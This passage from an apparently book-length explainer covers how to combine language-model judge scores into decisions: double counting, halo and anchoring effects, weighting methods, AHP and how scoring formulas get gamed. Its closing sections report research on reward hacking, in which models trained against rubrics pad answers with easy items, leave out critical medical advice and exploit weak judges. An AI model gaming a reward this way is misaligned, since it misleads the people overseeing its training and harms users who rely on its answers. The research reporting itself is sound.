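A system that splits judgments can make this mistake even when the model's answers are correct. If the model is asked separately for the expected reach and expected quality of each plan, code that multiplies the answers will choose Plan A. Multiplying averages is safe if the attributes vary independently within each plan. Otherwise the system has to ask about combinations, such as the chance that reach and quality are both good. An additive rule, when its conditions hold, has the advantage of needing only the separate averages.

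### Double counting

Adding scores goes wrong when two criteria measure the same thing. Suppose the council gives need, feasibility and cost realism equal weights, and an application scores 90, 45 and 40. Its total is 58, just short of the funding line. Then a committee adds "community impact" as a fourth, equally weighted criterion. The model reads the same paragraphs about underserved families and gives another 90. The total rises to 66 and the city funds the project. Need now counts for half of the decision instead of a third, although nobody voted to change its weight.

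Imagining a change in one criterion while the other stays fixed is a better test for double counting than checking correlations, because criteria can be correlated and still measure different things. In the Denver bullet case, the ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders matched closely but concerned different people. Less danger to bystanders is worth something even if the person shot is hurt just as badly, so both harms could belong in the sum, provided that the policymakers chose each weight knowing that the other harm was already included. But it is hard to imagine more community impact with no change in the need that the project meets, which suggests that the council has listed one value twice.

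### Two reports of the same fact

Bayes' rule has its own version of the problem. Suppose the city thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that an applicant's builder falsified invoices on an earlier job, a probability of 20%. Two newspapers report that he did. Each report is four times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. If the newspapers investigated separately, the odds become

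1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4

or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the second newspaper simply copied the first, its report would have appeared whether or not the accusation was true. Its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is 1. The odds are then 1/4 × 4 × 1 = 1, a probability of 50%.

Multiplying the two ratios is right only under conditional independence, which means that once the truth is settled, one report says nothing more about whether the other will appear. For the claim *H* and reports E₁ and E₂, the condition is

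P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same must hold when *H* is false. Honest investigators will usually agree, because they are looking at the same facts, and that does no harm. The danger is that they agree for some other reason and so make the same mistakes.

Partial copying causes most of the error that full copying does. Suppose each newspaper, on its own, would print the accusation in 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones, but the second copies the first half of the time. The second report's ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the probability that the accusation is true is 60%. The general remedy is to ask how much more likely the second report is if the accusation is true than if it is false, *given the first report*.

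When several judge models agree, their verdicts may not be independent evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of a panel of nine judges on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, so code that counted its verdicts as nine separate pieces of evidence would greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

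### The halo effect

A judge can also introduce a dependence between component scores that isn't in the council's values or the applications. In the halo effect, the judge's overall impression influences every component score. A reader who admires the writing in an application may rate the need, the plan and the budget more highly, even though the writing has no bearing on them. The council may then count the three high scores as separate findings when they reflect the same impression.

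Psychologists have written about the halo effect in human ratings at least since Edward Thorndike in 1920. It is hard to measure because good work tends to be good in several respects, so even scores without a halo effect will be correlated. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove what it could explain by essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, then measured how strongly the leftover parts of the five scores were correlated. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

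Whether that is worse than human raters is unclear. Sunkavalli first compared the judges with trained people who had scored different essays, in English, and the judges seemed to show as much halo as the people or more. When judges and people scored the same essays on the same traits, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Judge models, median | Judge models, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
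| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

However, the human raters' figures had been between 0 and 0.26 in the earlier analysis, which didn't include the judges. Because the measure changes so much when the judges are included, it can't settle the question, and Sunkavalli leaves it open.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports far higher correlations. Four judge models, all now old, compared chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93, even though the judges had instructions not to mix criteria. Some of this correlation may be real, since a better chatbot is probably better in several ways. The rubric also encouraged some of it by stating that short answers typically score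 higher on both correctness and conciseness.

### Separate questions and fresh contexts

The obvious remedy is to ask about one criterion per query. In Sunkavalli's test on six cheaper judges, this cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, with five of the six improving. The number of calls grows with the number of criteria, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that the cost rises much less than the number of calls.

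There is less evidence that separate questions lead to better decisions. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the scores greatly but left the ranking of the chatbots largely the same, so a city that switched methods would mainly have to reset its funding cutoff. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three judge models both ways on nine human-labelled datasets to compare them with cheaper classifiers, and reached the same main conclusions about accuracy and shared errors either way.

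Separate queries help only if each starts in a fresh context that contains no earlier scores. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT models score several attributes in a single reply and found that earlier scores influenced later ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores agreed less with experts' scores when coherence came later in the list.

Newer experiments suggest that a judge can't easily ignore a score it has seen. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, a note in the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score", which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rating fell by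 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. In a follow-up on one model and task, neither a warning to disregard the note nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

The random number was an earlier overall score, not a score on another criterion, and the note about a revision may itself have had some influence. Still, it is safest to leave earlier scores out of the prompt instead of asking the model to ignore them.

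Even in a fresh context, the judge still sees the application, so a bias towards confident prose would remain. The city could show the judge only the budget pages when asking about cost realism, though the judge might then miss a relevant fact elsewhere. Using a different model for each criterion might also help, but probably less than one would hope. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on one classifier's most confident mistakes, 96% of the judge models' verdicts repeated the classifier's answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

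### Testing the criteria

The council's preferences and the judge's scores need different tests. To test the preferences, an analyst can ask the council how many points of cost realism would make up for a loss of 10 points of need, first with feasibility at 90 and then at 30. If the answers differ much, need and cost realism aren't preferentially independent of feasibility. If uncertainty matters, the analyst can also offer the "together" and "apart" gambles and see whether the council is indifferent. The people who choose the weights have to answer these questions, because scored applications don't show what the council wants.

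Guidelines for writing rubrics often recommend independence in a narrower sense. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, requires that each rubric item test exactly one aspect and that its score not depend on the other items. This protects well against double counting and overlapping wording, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores can be added together, since the clinic's three scores fully meet the standard and their sum is still wrong.

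Engineers can test the judge by changing one thing in an application and seeing which scores change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used small edits of this kind on scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made a claim go further beyond its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should matter. In a comparison of seven judges set to be about equally stable, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the important ones.

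The method should adapt well to detecting halo, although the paper doesn't use it that way. Replacing a signed lease with an expired one should lower the feasibility score and leave the need score unchanged. Rewriting the whole application in a more confident tone should not change any score. Engineers would need to repeat each query to separate real changes in score from noise. They would also need to check both kinds of edit, because a judge that gave every application the same score would show no halo.

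Sometimes a single edit should change two scores. For example, cutting the staff budget in half makes the costs less believable and the project less feasible. In that case the problem is in the criteria, and prompting the judge to score more carefully won't help.

### Restructuring criteria that fail

A council that has listed one value twice can merge the two criteria, or keep both as separate questions and split a single weight between them. If independence fails only at the extremes, a veto may be enough, because the sum then has to be right only for the applications that pass the veto. The council can check this by repeating the trade-off questions with feasibility between 20 and 100, and keep the formula if the answers are stable across that range.

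If the attributes interact across their whole range, it helps to ask why each one matters. The council cares about feasibility because an infeasible project won't meet anyone's needs. It could ask the model for the project's benefit if it goes ahead and the probability that it does, then have code multiply the two. A project worth 80 with a 70% chance of going ahead scores 56, and the clinic scores 0. An unrealistic budget matters mostly because the money may run out halfway, so cost realism could be used as evidence for the probability instead of as a separate term.

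This version has a clear meaning, and the city could check the probabilities against what happens to the projects it funds. But to estimate each probability, the model would make a small holistic judgment, weighing the lease, the staff and the budget together. The council could split the probability again, into the chance that the project secures a building and the chance that it finishes within budget once it has one, and multiply the two.

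## How should the weights be set, and how much do they matter?

Multiplying a project's benefit by its chance of going ahead combines need and feasibility without any weights. Many attributes don't combine so simply, and then somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Asking people how important an attribute is tells you little unless they know how much the options differ on it.

In an additive rule, an attribute's weight stands for the value of moving from its worst level to its best, compared with the same move on the other attributes. A job-seeker may say that salary is her most important goal and still refuse a worse job that pays slightly more, as Pöyhönen (1998) points out in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*. Similarly, if every flat in London is cramped, a buyer there should give space a small weight, even if she cares about it a great deal. Morton and Fasolo (2009) use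 this example in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* and add that they refuse to answer direct questions about importance, which they consider meaningless.

Suppose every application to the city's grant scheme scores at least 60 on need this year. To separate them better, an official stretches the scale so that an old 60 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100. Each old point of need now equals 2.5 new points. If the council keeps the weight on need at 0.5, a difference in need counts 2.5 times as much against feasibility as before, even though nobody voted for that change.

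In general, if the new range is worth *T* times as much as the old one, a weight *w* should become

*T* × *w* / (*T* × *w* + 1 − *w*)

and the other weights should keep their proportions to each other. Here *T* is 0.4, so the weight on need should fall from 0.5 to 0.29, while feasibility rises to 0.43 and cost realism to 0.29. The table compares the application that scored 66 with a rival, listing scores on the old scale in the order need, feasibility, cost realism.

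| Application | Old scale and weights | New scale, old weights | New scale, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (80, 40, 70) | 66 | 51 | 51.4 |
| Rival (70, 60, 70) | 67 | 44.5 | 52.9 |

The wrong application wins when the weights are not adjusted. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns of the same effect in weighted-average methods.

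Changing the judge model could cause the problem by accident. If the new model puts nearly all need scores between 70 and 85 but spreads feasibility scores from 20 to 90, need can change the total by at most 7.5 points and feasibility by at most 21. Feasibility will then determine the result of most comparisons despite its smaller weight. That is fine if the applications really are so similar in need, but not if the new model just avoids extreme scores on that question.

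### Swing weighting

Swing weighting avoids the vague question about importance by asking people to value specific improvements. The council would work through five steps:

1. It chooses a low and a high level for each attribute, with sample applications to show what they look like. It picks 40 and 90 for need, 20 and 95 for feasibility, and 40 and 90 for cost realism. Feasibility starts at 20 because the veto already removes anything lower.
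2. It imagines an application at the low level on all three attributes and decides which one it would most like to raise to the high level. It chooses need and gives that improvement, called a swing, 100 points.
3. It values the other swings in comparison, giving 90 points to feasibility and 40 to cost realism.
4. The code divides each answer by the number of score points in the swing: 100/50 = 2 for need, 90/75 = 1.2 for feasibility and 40/50 = 0.8 for cost realism.
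5. The code divides these by their sum, which is 4, to get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The council valued the feasibility swing almost as highly as the need swing, but feasibility gets a much smaller weight because its swing covers more points. If the code first rescaled each attribute so that its low level was 0 and its high level was 100, the same answers would give weights of 0.43, 0.39 and 0.17. Both versions rank the applications identically, so residents can learn little from a published weight unless the city also publishes the scale.

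The council should then check whether it accepts the trade-offs these weights imply. Ten points of need make up for about 17 points of feasibility or 25 of cost realism. Trade-off weighting, another common method, starts with such trade-offs by having people judge what level of one attribute would exactly compensate for a change in another.

Both methods have biases. Pöyhönen found that people tend to move in even steps from whatever number they start with. For the same four attributes, someone might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70 when the most important one starts at 100, but 10, 20, 40 and 70 when the least important one starts at 10. The top attribute then gets a weight of 0.29 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested trade-off weighting on 336 people choosing an apartment.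 The weights depended on which attribute was the reference for the comparisons, and using both the most and the least important attributes as references reduced this effect.

### Neglecting the range

People often don't change an attribute's weight when its range changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, had students weight six attributes of apartments and of sites for a gas plant, then changed the range of one attribute and asked for new weights. They told the students to take ranges into account. Of 40 revised weights from the 20 students who could follow the instructions, 19 moved in the right direction and only one was correct. Most of the required changes were small, so random variation could have hidden some real adjustment.

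In a second experiment, the researchers made the change obvious. They told 34 students that fuel economy, which ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon across three cars, should get twice as much weight as the car's mass. They then doubled every mileage figure. The ratio of the weights should have gone from 2:1 to 4:1, but 24 students said it should stay the same, and five gave the right answer.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and don't update it for every new set of options. In *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that weights based on such an intuitive range were no better than other weights. They also varied the range under two weighting methods, and people adjusted their weights too little under both. The error was smaller when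 the weights were inferred by regression than when people stated the ratios directly.

The wording of the question also affects the weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which direct importance weights didn't change with the attribute's range. Morton and Fasolo's review concludes that swing and trade-off weights do change with the range, though less than they should.

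Real decisions can go wrong in the same way. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) describes a wind-farm study in which one stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. The stakeholder seems more likely to have compared "acceptance" with "cost" in general than to have weighed these specific amounts.

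### Splitting an attribute

A council can also change the weights by splitting one criterion into several. With equal weights on need, feasibility and cost realism, need counts for 1/3. If an official replaces need with three criteria, say local poverty, lack of existing services and number of residents affected, and keeps all the weights equal, need counts for 3/5. The three new criteria may measure different things, so this isn't necessarily double counting. But describing need in more detail has raised its weight without the council deciding that need matters more.

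Suppose one application scores 80 on need, 40 on feasibility and 70 on cost realism, while another scores 50, 80 and 80. With three equal weights, the second wins by 70 to 63. If need is then split into three criteria that each get the old need score, and all five criteria are weighted equally, the first wins by 70 to 62.

People make a milder version of this mistake when they choose the weights themselves. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives split into three, four, five or six attributes. Under several weighting methods, people gave significantly more weight to objectives described in more detail. The effect was somewhat smaller when the weights were worked out from overall judgments of the options. Weber and colleagues think detail makes an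 objective easier to notice and bring to mind.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that the early experiments drew conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend towards equal weights even when nobody weights the attributes equally. If three council members each put 0.8 on a different attribute and 0.1 on each of the other two, the average weight is 1/3 for every attribute. Splitting an attribute will then seem to raise its share of the average weights, whatever each member does.

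In an example from real data in Pöyhönen's thesis, people gave one objective an average weight of 0.53 when they weighted it as a whole, but gave its four parts an average total of 0.64. One person in that group was almost perfectly consistent, giving 0.77 and 0.79. Still, the later experiment behind these figures found that splitting does affect individuals, lowering the weight for some and raising it for others. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* attributes this mainly to people giving numbers that reflect the order of the attributes more than the strength of their preferences. Because the weights are then forced to sum to 1, any change in the list changes every weight.

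Warning people about the bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and students who were considering how to regulate a lake and river system. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias persisted, and some students treated the task as simply making their numbers match.

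Marttunen and colleagues looked for these effects in 61 real environmental and energy decisions. Nearly all used hierarchical weighting, in which people first weight the broad objectives and then divide each weight among its parts. That can produce the opposite problem. If people give two broad objectives similar weights without noticing that one has two parts and the other has six, each of the six gets too little weight. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights that allowed the comparison, the average weight per part was higher for the objective with the fewest parts than for the one with the most. The participants' real preferences are unknown, so some of these weights may have been right.

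Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a way to correct the numbers. They assume that people start from equal weights within each group of attributes and adjust too little towards what they really think. In a simple version, the stated weight is a mixture:

stated weight = *a* × equal share + (1 − *a*) × real weight

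Suppose a council member gives need a weight of 0.43 on the list of three criteria. On the list of five, where need is split into three, the member gives those three parts a total of 0.54. Need's equal share is 1/3 on the first list and 3/5 on the second. Only *a* = 0.4 and a real weight of 0.5 fit both answers. Jacobi and Hobbs collected a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical set of weights from each of a group of electric utility employees, and the answers fitted their assumption.

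It is unclear how common this pull towards equal weights is. *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) lists it among the biases that can seriously distort an analysis and are hard to correct. But Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of it in the weights of broad objectives, where the highest averaged 0.43 and the lowest 0.15. Their finding doesn't refute the model, because people who adjust too little from equal weights could still end up with unequal ones. A corrected weight is also a number that the council never gave, so it would be better to show members both versions and ask which they endorse than to have software replace their answers.

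### When rough weights are good enough

Errors in the weights often make little difference to the decision, which is partly why Dawes's equal-weight formulas did so well. Suppose two attributes, X and Y, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The formula X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X, and 2X + Y does the reverse, yet their totals have a correlation of 0.80. If each attribute has a variance of 1, each formula has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so the correlation is 4/5. By the same method, the city's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give totals that correlate at 0.94 with those from equal weights.

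For this reason, the students' mistakes about range rarely changed which option came out best. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt compared the best option under each student's revised weights with the best option under correctly revised weights, and the two options differed in only 3 of 40 cases.

If the attributes X and Y have a correlation of *r*, the two formulas correlate at (4 + 5*r*)/(5 + 4*r*).

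| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 |

In the last row, every gain on X comes with an equal loss on Y, and the two formulas rank the options in opposite orders. Shortlists tend to look like this because the options that are bad at everything have already been eliminated. In Denver, the choice among the last eight bullets still depended on the weights.

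Suppose the city has money for one more project and two applications left, both with 60 on cost realism. One scores 90 on need and 40 on feasibility, and the other scores 60 on need and 90 on feasibility. Both totals are 69, so moving 0.01 of weight between need and feasibility decides the winner. If the council can't defend its weights to that precision, it should discuss the two projects or admit that the formula can't separate them.

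Code can show which decisions depend on the weights. If feasibility and cost realism always split the remaining weight 3 to 2, the application that scored 66 stays above the funding line of 60 as long as the weight on need is above 0.29. Members who want 0.4 and members who want 0.7 can therefore fund it without agreeing on the weight. Pöyhönen describes methods that work this way, letting people state a range for each weight and narrowing the ranges only until one option clearly wins.

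### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, is one of the most widely used weighting methods. People compare attributes two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the council says that need is 2 times as important as feasibility and 3 times as important as cost realism, and that feasibility is 2 times as important as cost realism. The answers go into a matrix, with the reciprocals below the diagonal:

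| | Need | Feasibility | Cost realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Feasibility | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost realism | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

A common way to get the weights is to divide each entry by its column total and then average each row, which gives 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16.

The three answers don't quite agree, since 2 × 2 is 4 and the council said 3. AHP measures such disagreement with a consistency ratio. The code multiplies the matrix by the weights, divides each result by the matching weight and averages the answers to get a number called λ. For *n* attributes with perfectly consistent answers, λ equals *n*. The consistency ratio is

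(λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1) / RI

where RI, the random index, is the typical value of (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1) for random answers. It is 0.58 for three attributes. The council's λ is about 3.009, so its ratio is roughly 0.01, well below the usual limit of 0.1. If the council had said that need beats feasibility, feasibility beats cost realism and cost realism beats need, each by 2 to 1, the ratio would be 0.43 and it would have to think again.

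The check catches contradictions but doesn't show whether the answers reflect what people value. AHP questions usually leave out the ranges, so people can give consistent answers to a question with no clear meaning. The scale also limits the answers. With two attributes, going from 1 to 2 moves the larger weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while going from 8 to 9 moves it only from 0.89 to 0.90. When Pöyhönen and colleagues changed the number behind "strongly more important" from 5 to 2.33, people chose the phrase about as often (18% of the time, compared with 22% before), so the weights depended heavily on the numbers the software assigned to the words.

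The best-known criticism is rank reversal, in which a new option changes the order of two existing ones. In its original form, AHP divides the options' scores on each attribute by their sum. Suppose two projects compete on need and feasibility, with equal weights. Project A scores 20 and 75, and project B scores 80 and 25. The scores on each attribute sum to 100, so A gets 0.475 and B gets 0.525. Then a third project arrives with exactly the same scores as B. The need scores now sum to 180 and the feasibility scores to 125:

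- A gets 0.5 × 20/180 + 0.5 × 75/125 = 0.356.
- B gets 0.5 × 80/180 + 0.5 × 25/125 = 0.322.

A now wins, although nothing about A or B has changed. An ordinary weighted sum would have left B ahead by 52.5 to 47.5. Pöyhönen, following a 1983 paper by Valerie Belton and Tony Gear, attributes the reversal to the division. Adding the new option shrinks a point of need more than a point of feasibility, but the weights stay the same. This is another form of the official's mistake with the stretched scale.

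Saaty and other defenders replied that such reversals can be reasonable, because an option may be worth less once there are others like it. They also added a version that divides each score by the best score on that attribute instead of by the sum, which keeps B ahead in this example. The first argument has some force, since a city may well not want two similar clinics. But the council should then make variety an explicit consideration and decide how much it is worth, instead of leaving that to a side effect of the arithmetic.

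### Pairwise comparisons from language models

In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had models carry out the whole process, from choosing and comparing criteria to scoring the options. They tested four small or older models on 60 legal questions, such as how distinctive a trademark is. The models either answered directly after seeing some examples or used AHP in one of four ways: in a single reply, in three steps, divided among several copies of the model with roles that the researchers wrote, or divided among copies with roles that a coordinating model created.

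| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68.3% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| AHP in one reply | 66.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| AHP in three steps | 43.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| AHP, written roles | 36.7% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| AHP, created roles | – | – | 65.0% | 81.7% |

Only GPT-4o-mini improved, and its best result was about five more correct answers out of 60. The other three models did worse with every version of AHP tested. Current models would probably follow the steps more reliably, but these results give no reason to expect AHP alone to improve accuracy. When the models ranked universities, AHP with created roles moved GPT-4o-mini's ranking closer to one published ranking and further from another, and did the reverse for Qwen's.

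People found the method hard too. Ten pairs of law students, trained by a specialist, each produced criteria and comparisons for two groups of questions. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of the 20 resulting sets because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent.

The arithmetic also needs checking. The paper's formula for the version with several copies divides by row totals, whereas AHP divides by column totals. Applied to the council's matrix, the paper's formula would reverse the weights to 0.16, 0.30 and 0.54, making cost realism the most important attribute. This may be only a slip in the notation, but it is a good reason to have the model supply only the comparisons and to calculate the weights in tested code.

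These questions also have correct answers, whereas there is no answer key for how much weight to give need relative to feasibility. The models chose new criteria and weights for each question. If a city did this, it would judge each applicant by different values, which a published formula is meant to prevent.

### Who answers for the weights

When the council sets the weights through swing questions, its members are clearly responsible for them, can explain them and can be voted out over them. In practice, weights often come from people who don't make the decision. Among the 61 cases that Marttunen and colleagues studied, the weights came from stakeholders in 33, from experts in 17 and from policymakers or other decision-makers in only three. Environmental objectives received an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22, perhaps partly because few participants would have had to pay for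 the projects. A council can consult stakeholders and experts, but it should vote on the final weights itself.

Equal weights need no elicitation and look impartial. They are a sensible default when the options differ widely and nobody has better information. But they let whoever writes the list of criteria control how much each objective counts, because splitting or merging criteria changes an objective's share of the total weight. The council can prevent this by fixing the weights of the broad objectives before anyone divides them into criteria.

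A city could also fit weights to its past funding decisions with a regression, much as developers fit reward weights to people's preferences when they train models. People then don't have to state weights themselves, and the experiments on splitting and ranges suggest that weights inferred from overall judgments are somewhat less biased. But the regression also picks up past habits. If earlier councils favoured well-connected groups, and those groups wrote more believable budgets, it will put too much weight on cost realism. Council members could instead rate a few dozen invented applications and see which weights their ratings imply. With either method, the weights describe how people have judged applications, and the council still has to decide whether to keep judging them that way.

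Weights from a language model are the easiest to get and the hardest to justify. If the city uses them unexamined, the model is again deciding how much need should count, but once for all applicants instead of case by case. Asking the model to explain its weights may not help much, since how bad models said medical errors would be often didn't match the diagnoses they gave. The model's weights can still be useful as a draft if the council adopts them before anyone sees the scores, so that no one can pick weights to suit a favourite. Because people tend to stay close to the first number they see, council members should answer the swing questions themselves before looking at the model's suggestions.

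## Who can game the formula, and what limits it?

Even carefully chosen weights can produce bad decisions if someone exploits them. Gaming the formula means raising a score without improving what it should measure, or choosing weights to get a result someone wants. The city's applicants have the most obvious motive, because they can see from the published formula which improvements would raise their scores.

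### Rewarding the part that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in employment. They considered workers who divide their effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Paying for the measured tasks draws more effort to them, and if all the tasks compete for the same hours, that effort comes out of the unmeasured ones.

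Suppose the city funds a tutoring group whose staff work 40 hours a week, and the benefit to children equals the hours spent recruiting them multiplied by the hours spent teaching them. Under a flat grant, the staff split their time evenly, which gives a benefit of 20 × 20 = 400. The city then starts paying for each child enrolled, and the staff move to 35 hours of recruiting and 5 of teaching. If enrolment grows in proportion to recruiting, it rises by 75%. The city counts this rise without error, but the benefit falls to 35 × 5 = 175.

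Counting enrolment more carefully wouldn't help. The city would have to measure teaching as well, pay less for enrolment, or go back to a flat grant. The model can therefore explain why some employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentives. Applicants scored by a formula likewise gain by neglecting whatever the council left off the list.

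### Heart transplants after 2018

On 18 October 2018, the US transplant network changed how it ranks adults waiting for a donated heart. The old system had three broad tiers, with most patients in the top one. The new system has six, and priority depends heavily on the mechanical support a patient receives. According to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, the change lowered the priority of stable patients with an implanted pump, who can live at home, and raised that of patients on temporary support. Temporary support includes balloon pumps, which doctors thread into the aorta to help the heart, and ECMO, a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs.

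The device served as a sign of how ill the patient was, but doctors choose the device. The review *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* reports that balloon pump use before a transplant rose by more than 300%. In *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP*, the odds that a transplant patient was on a balloon pump were 5.4 times as high after the change, and the share on ECMO rose from 1.4% to 5.8%.

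*Impact of the new heart allocation policy* looked at patients with certain less common heart conditions, who generally don't benefit from such devices. Most joined the list in the fourth tier but were in the second by the time of their transplant. They apparently moved up because they were treated with balloon pumps, not through the exceptions that the rules provide for their conditions.

Whether this did any harm is less clear. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compared high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO before and after the change. The share on a balloon pump rose from 12% to 42%. The wait fell from 71 days to 19, and deaths on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7%. Three-year survival after a transplant hardly changed (86% and 85%).

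A temporary device makes more sense for a 19-day wait than for a 71-day one, so some doctors may have had good medical reasons for choosing it. But deaths in the high-urgency group would also fall if doctors moved patients who were less ill into that group by putting them on pumps. The before-and-after figures can't separate these explanations, and they don't show who waited longer because someone else moved up.

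The rules do limit the use of balloon pumps to gain priority. To enter the second tier, a patient on one must also meet strict criteria for blood pressure and blood flow, which doctors can't choose as easily as they can choose a treatment. The city could likewise give feasibility points only for a lease that the landlord has confirmed, not for a paragraph promising one.

### Training a model against a rubric

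A language model trained against a rubric, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, faces a similar incentive and gets far more attempts than any hospital or applicant. The usual reward is a normalised weighted sum,

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 if not. Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights, and the code keeps the result between 0 and 1.

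Suppose a parent describes a baby with a dangerous fever. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to go to hospital now, and 1 point for each of eight easier items, such as mentioning fluids. An answer with the hospital instruction and three easier items scores 8/13, or 0.62, and so does an answer that covers all eight easier items but never mentions the hospital. If the model can't reliably recognise the emergency but can always mention fluids, it will learn to cover the easier items instead.

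*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September, measured this incentive before any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

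They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, against the weighted sum. Its score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for what they call appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is scored on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, about whether an answer gets the decision right for the patient. The answers also became four times as long. Told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

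The damage varied by subject. Similar scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why the writing scores rose.

### Fooling the judge and satisfying the rubric

Gaming by a model in training is usually called reward hacking. The model can get undeserved points because the judge credits something that isn't there, or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the training judge had newly credited and measured how much of their weight a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

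Under the weak judge, the rejected share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same types of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, implied a claim without stating it, or covered the right topic but not the specific statement the rubric asked for. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

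The stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. In medicine, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while those without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it can go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while less than 9% went to checking whether claims were true or penalising unwanted content.

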